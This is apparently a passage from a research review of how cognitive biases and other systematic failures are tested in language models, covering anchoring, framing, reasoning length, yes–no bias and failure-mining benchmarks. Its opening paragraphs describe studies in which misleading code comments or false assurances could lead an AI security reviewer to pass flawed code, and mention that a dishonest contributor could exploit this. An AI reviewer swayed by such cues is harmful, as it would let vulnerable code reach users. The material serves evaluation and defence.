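They also cite a contrary result from Thornton (2026). *Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers* found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples. But comments are a different kind of cue from scan results, and a benchmark of that size can miss moderate effects. For example, if one model lost ten detections and gained three, the net loss of seven would not be statistically significant. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every reassuring statement works on every model. Shahriar and colleagues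 did show that a dishonest contributor could exploit the cues they studied to get flawed code past a reviewing model.

Rewording the notes did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but the gain on new functions was only 8 points and could have been due to chance. Having the model check the notes in a separate step, then showing it which claims the code contradicted, worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, Qwen-Plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could also be due to chance.

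### Labels on competing programs

Developers also use models to choose between two pieces of code. *Bias in the Loop*, published in April 2026, tested three such models on 5,352 pairs, each with one good answer and one bad. It attached a label to the first answer and tested two small Qwen models with the correct answer in either position. The table shows how accurately one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, judged programs written for a given task.

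| Label on the first answer | Correct answer first, % | Correct answer second, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 52.6 |
| A refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 51.9 |
| Confident tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 50.5 |
| Extended, detailed response | 30.4 | 72.1 | 51.2 |
| From "minority groups" | 48.1 | 58.0 | 53.1 |

The labels strongly affected which answer the model picked but barely changed its average accuracy. With no label, the model chose the first answer 61% of the time when that answer was correct and 56% of the time when it was wrong. With the "refined" label, those figures rose to 87% and 83%. As in the security tests, the cue changed how likely the model was to give a particular answer but not how well it could find the right one.

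This judge was close to guessing, so it had little ability to lose. The other Qwen model, Qwen3-4B, was more accurate, and the "refined" label left its average almost unchanged too, at 71.1% compared with 71.5% without a label. But it gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time. The third judge, a GPT model, was tested only on pairs with the correct answer first. The "refined" label raised its accuracy from 80% to 89%, but without the reversed order we can't tell whether it judged better or just chose the first answer more often.

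Some of these labels could be useful evidence of an answer's quality. The full "refined" label said that someone had edited the answer for clarity and correctness, which usually improves a program. The label about minority groups isn't evidence of quality, but it made Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about 13 points less likely to choose the first answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

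## Whether longer reasoning removes the biases

In dual-process theories of the mind, fast, automatic judgment produces biases such as anchoring, and slow deliberation can override them. Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which many people compare to deliberation. Kraishan tested whether more written reasoning shrinks the biases, as it should if it works like human deliberation. The biases did not shrink, but the length of the models' reasoning varied much less than the design intended.

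### Requested and actual reasoning

Kraishan took 30 test items from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias, and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already invested). Kraishan tested seven models from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 each had a reasoning version and an ordinary one, while GPT-5.1 was a single model run with its reasoning switched on and off.

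Kraishan tested each reasoning model at four reasoning limits, from 0 to 8,192 tokens, and ran both versions of every item ten times at each limit. Including the ordinary models and an extra anchoring test, there were 12,350 calls. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model kept reasoning even at a limit of zero, so Kraishan excluded those 1,300 calls from the analysis. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens each model used.

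| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude followed the limits, and it never came near the larger ones. The service that passed on the requests converted all three of GPT-5.1's limits into the same general effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. Judged by the requested limits, GPT-5.1 would have appeared to reason eight times as much at the highest limit as at 1,024, when the true amounts were almost equal. Kraishan therefore measured reasoning by the tokens consumed.

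### Switching reasoning on

In all four families, the reasoning model had a slightly higher absolute bias score than its ordinary counterpart. The average difference was +0.031 (p = .157), about a third of a step on an 11-point scale. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so reasoning may not have made the biases worse. But it is also unlikely to have reduced bias on these items by more than about 4%, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.010 to +0.074 and the ordinary models scored roughly 0.25.

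No model's bias reliably fell as it used more tokens. Kraishan estimated how much the absolute score changed with each doubling of the token count. For Claude the change was +0.003, indistinguishable from zero (p = .372). For GPT-5.1 it was +0.008 (p = .018), but GPT-5.1 used either no reasoning tokens or about 117, so Kraishan treats this result as a comparison between some reasoning and none.

Much the same is true of Claude, which averaged 437 and 620 tokens with reasoning on, a difference of only half a doubling, and zero with it off. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned at greater length, but their averages hardly differed from one token limit to the next. The study is therefore good evidence about switching reasoning on, especially in GPT-5.1, where nothing else changed, but weak evidence about making reasoning longer. Kraishan draws no conclusion about reasoning beyond roughly 3,400 tokens,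 and the models date from around 2025, so they are not the strongest of late 2026.

A model can also avoid many intuitive mistakes without writing any reasoning. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, which returns only a choice and a probability for each option. On nine puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, including the bat and ball, Jev was right in all 4,500 responses. It was less reliable on new material. On a problem like the one about Linda the bank teller, it chose correctly all 500 times with the original wording but wrongly all 500 times with an edited version.

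### Biases that ran backwards

Kraishan's third result is about the direction of the biases. The table gives each bias's average signed score, where a positive score matches the human pattern. The p-values are corrected for testing six biases.

| Bias | Average signed score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | .037 |
| Availability | −0.035 | .256 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | .197 |
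| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | .227 |
| Framing effect | −0.336 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | .256 |

Only anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment ran in the opposite direction in all seven models, but with five items per bias, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. Loss aversion had the largest average effect, but its five items varied so much that the true average could be near zero.

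Because all seven models answered the same five items, items that happened to favor one direction could make every model lean that way, although Kraishan argues that this could not happen. Jev's responses show that the effect of wording can reverse from one item to another. In the disease problem, describing deaths instead of lives saved raised the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points, as one would expect from people. In an edited scenario, the loss wording lowered it by 11 points.

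The framing result also contradicts the benchmark it came from, where the average framing score was +0.41. Kraishan lists three differences that might explain this: more repetitions of each item, fewer items, and newer models.

Another possible explanation is a difference in the formulas. Both studies multiply the shift by the benchmark's direction factor, k, but they may subtract the answers in opposite orders. Suppose a model, as a person might, rates a project 5 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the description is positive and 3 when it is negative. With k = +1 and both reference points at zero, the formula from Malberg and colleagues gives (5 − 3)/5, or +0.40, while Kraishan's gives (3 − 5)/6, or −0.33. These figures are close to the two studies' averages. When an anchor is above both answers, the formulas agree in sign, so a mistake in the order of subtraction could make framing look reversed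 while anchoring still looked human.

This is a reason to check the result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. Kraishan states that a positive score always means the human direction, so the code may already adjust k. The code and data are public, so this is easy to check.

Other recent work on framing gives mixed results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that in one condition OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reversed the human pattern, preferring the gamble under the gain wording, but this finding rests on very few scenarios. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models that answer without reasoning chose a safe option more often when its description mentioned lives saved than when it mentioned lives lost, as people do. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles that involved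 either gains or losses. Switching between gains and losses strongly affected the choices of conversational models but had very little effect on reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

Those two models are also in Kraishan's study, but the tasks differ. A model can choose between gambles by calculating which is worth more on average, but no calculation determines how highly to rate a project with an 80% success rate. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to training in mathematical reasoning, based on comparisons between related open models. More explanation did not always help, since models usually came closer to maximizing the average payoff when they gave a one-sentence reason than when they gave a mathematical one. However, the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles.

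### Is the human list the wrong checklist?

Kraishan suggests that the reversals may come from heavy training on human preferences. Earlier studies had found human-like errors fading between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the same trend might have continued until the models overcorrected. Kraishan presents this as an interpretation and did not test models before and after such training.

There is some evidence that newer models overcorrect. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models how likely an outcome was, then told them in a separate prompt that it had happened and asked what they would have predicted without knowing. People in this position tend to give too high a figure, which is hindsight bias. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower figures than when they had not been told the outcome. The shifts were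 small, probably a few percentage points, and Jhang does not identify their cause. The instruction to set the outcome aside may have contributed, since removing it raised Sonnet's figures by 3.9 points.

For biases that are reliably reversed, Kraishan concludes that "the familiar human bias catalog is the wrong checklist". An auditor who asked whether a model responds to framing as people do would answer no and miss an equally large shift in the opposite direction.

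This is a good argument against scoring in only one direction, but a weaker one against the list. The list supplied the framing cue, which moved the answers by a third of the scale. If the reversal is real, the list's predicted direction was wrong. A flip rate or an absolute score would have detected the shift in either direction. But random answers also raise an absolute score, and without a correct prediction of direction the auditor has less evidence to rule them out. The conclusion covers only framing, since none of the other reversals was reliable.

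Another problem with the absolute score is that some reversals may not be faults. Kraishan notes that a model which always took the option worth more on average would produce the reversed loss aversion. That policy is reasonable for a company making many small bets, but the comparison between reasoning and ordinary models counts it as bias. This could matter a good deal, because framing and loss aversion together account for about half of the average absolute score. The policy might also explain why results vary so much across the loss aversion items, since the size of the possible win varies and so the option worth more on average can change from item to item.

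### Why studies of anchoring disagree

Every model in Kraishan's study still showed anchoring, from +0.11 in the Qwen3 reasoning model to +0.20 in the ordinary Claude. Two studies from 2025 had reported that reasoning models resist anchors better.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) includes 60 questions that first ask whether a quantity is higher or lower than some number, such as whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords. Another 40 questions follow an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." The table shows the percentage of questions on which five of the 11 models tested were clearly anchored.

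| Model | Higher-or-lower questions | Irrelevant numbers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 20.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 33.3 | 5.0 | 22.0 |

The reasoning models did best overall, but they were also large, and they had almost no advantage over GPT-4o, a strong model without built-in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 19 of the higher-or-lower questions and GPT-4o on 22, but GPT-4o did slightly better with irrelevant numbers. Huang and colleagues compared different models rather than one model with and without reasoning, so size and training could explain the differences.

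Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, came closer to a matched comparison. They had models haggle over 161 items from online listings, and in one condition the seller opened above its target price. The buyer scored 1 for paying its own target price and 0 for paying the most it should accept. The high opening lowered the score of Qwen2.5, an ordinary model, by 0.41, and that of QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, by only 0.26. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did no better than GPT-4o, with a drop of 0.40 compared with 0.38. When the researchers told the buyers about the seller's tactic, the drop was about 0.20 for Qwen2.5 and zero for QwQ, and 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.20 for o1.

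Reasoning therefore helped o1 only after a warning that the opening price was a ploy. Without that warning, a high opening price is some evidence of what the seller will accept, so a buyer has reason to consider it. An arbitrary number in a question about a marketing budget gives no such evidence, but the model may not recognize that it is arbitrary.

Uncertainty may explain more of the disagreement. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that confident models resisted anchors whether or not their answers were correct. Longer reasoning could therefore reduce anchoring on questions with a findable answer, by making the model more confident in that answer. It could do little on questions with no correct answer, such as how large a budget should be. Kraishan's anchoring items are of the second kind. Nobody has tested this explanation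 by varying the length of reasoning on both kinds of question.

An anchor can affect the newest models' answers in one setting but not in another. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models a search tool and questions about invented people and events. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and the researchers swapped their order. Putting the document with the wrong answer first raised the share of wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers supplied all the relevant documents in full, the order made no difference for either model.

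The two models went wrong at different stages. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials in which it opened the right document and in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the right document and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those trials. The agents had only three actions for searching and reading, so they could not check everything. They had some reason to favor the top search result, since it is often the most relevant, but not to keep favoring it after reading a document that contradicts it.

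### Instructions as a remedy

Kraishan also tried instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five items and in five of the seven models. The average reduction was 0.015, about 9% of the effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Five items are too few to settle the matter, because even a reduction on all five gives p = .063 on a sign test. Kraishan recommends the instruction only as an easy remedy worth testing.

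It is not obvious why restating an anchor would weaken its effect. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor in its reasoning more often on questions where the anchor influenced its answer. This doesn't rule out the remedy, since a model that relies on a number will tend to mention it, but it suggests that mentioning the number does not by itself protect against anchoring.

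Telling models to think harder has not worked well against anchoring. When Huang and colleagues told two small models to think carefully, the share of anchored questions rose slightly, from 34.7% to 36.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40% to 43% for Qwen2.5 7B. Having the models set out a standard for judging the question before answering lowered Llama's share to 24.7% but left Qwen's at 40.8%. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024; journal version 2026) reports that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor removed the effect in GPT models. Showing both a high and a low anchor helped when the model's unanchored answer lay between them. The study did not test reasoning models, so it doesn't show that trained reasoning fails too.

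Jhang tested another remedy, asking each model for five estimates with weights and taking the weighted average. People can sometimes improve a judgment by averaging several of their own guesses. Each anchor was described as the output of a random generator but was actually the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. On Jhang's index, 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. Asking for five estimates lowered the index for Qwen3 8B from 0.946 to 0.338 but raised it for gpt-oss-120b from 0.039 to 0.197. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed little anchoring to begin with. GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly, which would protect it from these anchors without making it resistant to anchoring in general.

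The same request could also make answers less accurate. In a small pilot on probability problems, asking GPT-4o mini for five estimates raised its average error from 10.9 to 19.3 percentage points, while asking it to work through how the evidence changes the probability lowered the error to 6.4. The second request specifies what to calculate, and it resembles the most effective remedy Sovrano and colleagues found for programming dilemmas, which was to state the relevant best practices before deciding.

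Xiao and Yu tried a more specific instruction in trials where the user had suggested a wrong answer. They told the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 percentage points, although it opened opposing documents hardly more often than before. Qwen3-Next opened them much more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. MiniMax M2.5 also opened more of them, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

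## Failures that a list of human biases misses

A list of human biases can only suggest failures that resemble human ones. Researchers have found other kinds in other ways, in one case by accident while testing for a human bias.

### A tendency to answer "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the moral decisions and advice of chat models with people's decisions. In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. Among other biases, the paper examined omission bias, the preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. In the moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did.

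That result has two possible causes if every question asks about acting. A model that answers "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help your roommate?" may be biased towards inaction, or it may be biased towards answering "no". In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues therefore reworded the dilemmas so that the same decision was sometimes a "yes" and sometimes a "no". The matching question here would be "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Answering "no" to both questions is contradictory, because the first answer means staying and the second means leaving. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in this way, but people did not.

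Suppose a model says "yes" to 30% of questions that ask whether to act and to 40% of matching questions that ask whether not to act. It then favors action 30% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. The average of 45% indicates a slight preference for inaction, or omission bias, and the 30-point gap measures the model's tendency to answer "no". A researcher who used only the first wording would report a much stronger omission bias than the model has.

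Cheung and colleagues repeated the test with 491 people, using everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. People were somewhat inconsistent, but the gap for even the most consistent model was about twice as large.

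Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one that was only pretrained, one further trained as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was further trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that training models to be good chatbots probably caused both. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's responses are not enough to detect such biases. This is plausible because someone rating one reply at a time may find each "no" sensible and not see that the replies contradict each other.

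The comparison covers only one family of models, and Itzhak and colleagues traced most of the biases they measured to pretraining rather than chatbot training. But if chatbot training did produce the yes–no bias, people compiling a list of human biases would have had no reason to include it, because humans never go through that training.

The catalogue does contain a similar bias, acquiescence bias, which survey researchers have long known as people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for it and found that they leaned towards "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, relabelling the neutral options A and B as "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers choosing B, now "no", by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Testing for a human bias can therefore reveal this fault, but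 only if the score registers shifts in both directions, as with the reversed biases in Kraishan's study.

### Separating the word from the verdict

Even a pair of opposite questions doesn't show why a model favors "no". The model could favor the word itself, rejecting what the question proposes, or the second option, which is usually "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these explanations using 20 moral dilemmas and ten newer models, tested in 23 configurations. Huang asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, and swapped the order of "yes" and "no". Another set of questions replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang calls any remaining preference for affirming what the question proposes "verdict attachment".

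The table shows scores for three models with reasoning turned off. Scores range from −1 to +1, and a negative score means the model is biased towards answering "no", choosing the second option or rejecting the proposal.

| Model | Overall yes–no shift | Due to the word | Due to position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
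| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had hardly any preference for rejection once the words "yes" and "no" were removed, although it appears to reject almost everything on yes/no questions. GPT-5.6 Luna had the largest verdict attachment of all the models but appears almost unbiased on those questions, presumably because a pull towards the word "no" offset a pull towards affirming the proposal. Yes/no questions alone cannot separate these two effects. The Claude figures are less certain because Huang had fewer usable answers than planned from the two Claude models.

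Answering "no" to both of Huang's questions is more legitimate than answering "no" to both questions about the meeting, because a person can be neutral about an action but must either leave a meeting or stay. This might explain some of the double "no" answers, but it can't explain why the order of the options mattered.

Turning on reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall shift by 0.70. Letting models state their decision in their own words avoided the problem, since there was no "yes" or "no" to favor. Two other models then classified each decision and agreed 99.3% of the time.

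Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes that seem even more trivial, such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral views did not hold up.

### Predicting errors from what a model learned to do

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted language models' errors from how the models are trained. They reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word of internet text should be more accurate when the task, the input or the correct answer is of a common kind, even when frequency has no bearing on what is correct. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

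The best-known result is about shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding a message means moving every letter back by that number, whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The table shows this and three other comparisons for GPT-4, in percent correct.

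| Task | What varied | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97 | 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42 | 23 |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | The input | 21 | 11 |

The size of the shift also affected whether GPT-4 decoded a message correctly. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a message about something that was not planned from the beginning, but with a shift of 12 it turned the same message into a fluent, wrong sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

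These are clear errors because the instructions determine every letter. Guessing a likely sentence would be right if only some of the letters were readable.

Jones and Steinhardt's prediction that Codex would fall back on common programs is similar, and they based it on the availability bias. The cipher result is further from anything in the catalogue. The catalogue describes errors of judgment, and decoding a shift cipher calls for no judgment, so a tester working through the entries would have had little reason to try one. People may also find a likely sentence easier to decode, though, since they can guess the end from the beginning.

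Later work found that reasoning helped but did not immediately remove the effect. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that prompting strong models to reason step by step significantly improved their decoding. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model often did better than earlier ones, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. These models are now two or more years old, so the percentages are out of date, but the way McCoy and colleagues arrived at the prediction is still useful.

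They use it to criticize tests designed for people, which may reveal only what models and humans have in common. But with their own approach, they could not have predicted a yes–no bias that came from training chatbots, because they analyzed pretraining and left later training for future work.

### Wrong answers that people seldom give

Models can also fail a test of human bias without making the human mistake. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models 12 tasks from psychology, ten times each. They counted a wrong answer as human-like if it matched the bias the task was designed to reveal. The table converts their percentages into counts out of 120 answers per model.

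| Model | Wrong, human-like | Wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 18 |
| Bard | 10 | 39 |
| Claude 2 | 15 | 26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 84 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 46 |

Only 80 of the 419 wrong answers (19%) were human-like. One of the others was Llama 2 7B's response to a question about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. The response included the statement that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, but its conclusion was that the choice didn't matter. In one Bard response, the reasoning correctly identified two letters to turn over, but the final answer included only one of them.

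The models date from 2023, and some of these errors may reflect general weakness, like the errors small GPT-3 models made on Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles. Without the three Llama 2 models, the human-like share rises to 29%, which is still low for tasks that psychologists chose because people fail them in a particular way.

The answers were also inconsistent. A model could solve a task on one attempt and reason illogically on the next, so a single attempt at each task would have been misleading.

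### Starting from a model's mistakes

Another approach is to collect mistakes first and look for patterns afterwards. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, automated this for CLIP, a model that many image generators use to represent text as numbers. They searched for pairs of captions that CLIP represented almost identically but a second text model treated as different in meaning. They then had GPT-4 describe what the pairs had in common. One pattern was that CLIP ignored quantifiers, so an image generator using it treated "a few books" and "many books" alike. This method doesn't require a theory of human error, but it can only find failures in which a model confuses two inputs. It would miss cases where a model represents a caption correctly and then draws the wrong picture.

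Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, began by collecting social media posts in which newly released models got elementary questions wrong. They used these and other examples to define 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or reordering a string, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and so simple that failure by a leading model would look absurd.

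Four people answered each candidate question without tools, and Kelly and colleagues dropped questions that fewer than three got right. After a further check for ambiguity, they kept 136 questions and three close variants of each, 544 in total. Each of 18 recent models answered all of them six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. But when success meant answering a question and its variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, they averaged 85.8%.

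About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow. More reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its rate of consistent success from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

People and models tended to struggle with different skills. Across 19 of the skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models. The two groups' scores come from partly different questions, all written to make models fail, so the correlation may not hold for other tasks. On these questions, though,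 a tester who focused on the skills people find hard would mostly have missed the ones models find hard.

Some failures resembled ones already known from psychological tests. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. GPT-3 had made the same kind of mistake when Binz and Schulz changed the bat-and-ball puzzle.

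Kelly and colleagues' selection rules limit the benchmark to single exchanges with an answer that is easy to check, and to failures that a layperson would recognize. The programs in which Codex deleted too many files would not have qualified. The rules could also exclude rare failures. If each of the five models got a question wrong one time in 20, there would still be a 36% chance that all 20 tries were correct and the question was excluded.

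Finding a failure this way also gives little idea where the next one will be. Among the better models, failing a question only weakly predicted failing its variants. In one set of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors. Kelly and colleagues don't explain what made that variant hard.

*JaggedBench*, a 2026 benchmark, searches for weaknesses automatically. A paper that cites it groups it with studies that mostly vary difficult problems, such as competition mathematics, so it is likely to find different failures from those that a collection of elementary questions would find.

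### How much a clean result covers

Suppose a researcher tests one bias with 300 independent paired prompts and the model's decision never changes. If the true flip rate is *f*, the probability of seeing no flips is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The researcher can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the flip rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives a quick approximation of this bound. A model that made a million such decisions could still flip on nearly 10,000 of them. Huang makes the same point about the two models that classified free-text decisions. They never chose opposite sides in 22,471 cases where both found a clear decision, which puts the true rate of such disagreements below about 0.02%.

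The pairs must also be independent. If the 300 pairs were ten near-copies of each of 30 scenarios, they might provide little more information than 30 pairs, and the bound would rise to about 10%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of pair tested. A researcher who used only the sets of Sovrano and colleagues' anchoring dilemmas from the two GPT generators would have found almost no flips and missed the much higher rate on the third set. Because a clean result on one set may not hold on another set for the same bias, it can't rule out a bias that nobody tested.

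Testing every bias in the catalogue would not solve this. Shahriar and colleagues cite a count of more than 150 heuristics, and the chart that Malberg and colleagues used has 188 entries. The totals differ partly because the entries lack firm boundaries and some overlap, as Malberg and colleagues found when they chose their 30 biases. More importantly, a researcher who has tested 150 of the 188 biases has covered about 80% of the chart, but nobody can say what percentage of a model's possible failures that represents.

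A better way to check coverage is to count how many failures found by other means the list would have predicted. The figures above give two rough estimates, 19% of the wrong answers in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study and perhaps 8% of those in the study by Kelly and colleagues. Neither set of wrong answers is a random sample of failures, and the second figure would be higher without the questions about images, which bias tests seldom include. Even so, both figures suggest that the list misses most failures.

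Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a good score on a bias list does not guarantee good decisions.

### Humans as one analogy among several

Jones and Steinhardt do not present their method as exhaustive. They describe humans as a "reference system", something similar enough to a model to suggest hypotheses about it. Other references, such as evolution or complex systems, might reveal other errors, they write. They add that models could fail in ways no known system does, so researchers also need "intrinsic" methods, which characterize a model's errors without comparing it to another system. McCoy and colleagues' predictions from the training task come close to being intrinsic, as does the search for captions that CLIP confuses.

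In 2022 Steinhardt also published rough weights for analogies for thinking about future AI systems. Current machine learning received 4, complex systems 3, thought experiments 2 and humans only 0.3, about 3% of the total. The low weight for humans is consistent with Steinhardt's building a test method on human psychology, because the weights were for forecasting and Steinhardt noted that the right ones depend on the question. Forecasters have to rely on an analogy before anyone can check it, but testers can check a prediction within hours, so a misleading analogy wastes only the tests it inspired.

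Comparing models with people can also lead a researcher to see failures that aren't there. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Rathkopf, 2026) describes two ways this happens, one of which is overlooking a side factor that stops a model from showing an ability it has. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries in Kelly and colleagues' study, apparently because of safety filters. Treating those refusals as correct would raise its score for consistent success from 63.0% to 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues kept them as failures because a model should answer such harmless questions. That is reasonable for judging usefulness, but a refusal doesn't show that the model cannot count.

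The other mistake is to dismiss a model's strategy as incompetent because people would do the task differently. Rathkopf proposes combining behavioral experiments with studies of a model's internal workings, and revising the tests as researchers learn which abilities and mechanisms a task draws on. Bias tests like those Jones and Steinhardt introduced use only behavior. They are fairly safe from the second mistake when they judge only the answer. But a model that fails to choose an option, as the smallest Llama often did, can easily distort a bias score.

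The list is still worth using because its predictions are specific and inexpensive to test. Malberg and colleagues ran 30,000 tests on 20 models for less than $800. Kelly and colleagues' benchmark required 1,260 answers from human volunteers or raters and an audit that rejected 115 of the 251 sets of questions people could solve. The benchmark shows that models fail, but a bias prediction also specifies the cue, the direction of the error and often a marker to search for in the output. Jones and Steinhardt used attribute substitution to predict that Codex would drop conditions from a request to delete files, before anyone had seen it do so.

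Researchers can also add a bias to the list without a human precedent, as they could with the yes–no bias once Cheung and colleagues had found it. Anyone can now test for that bias with a pair of opposite questions.
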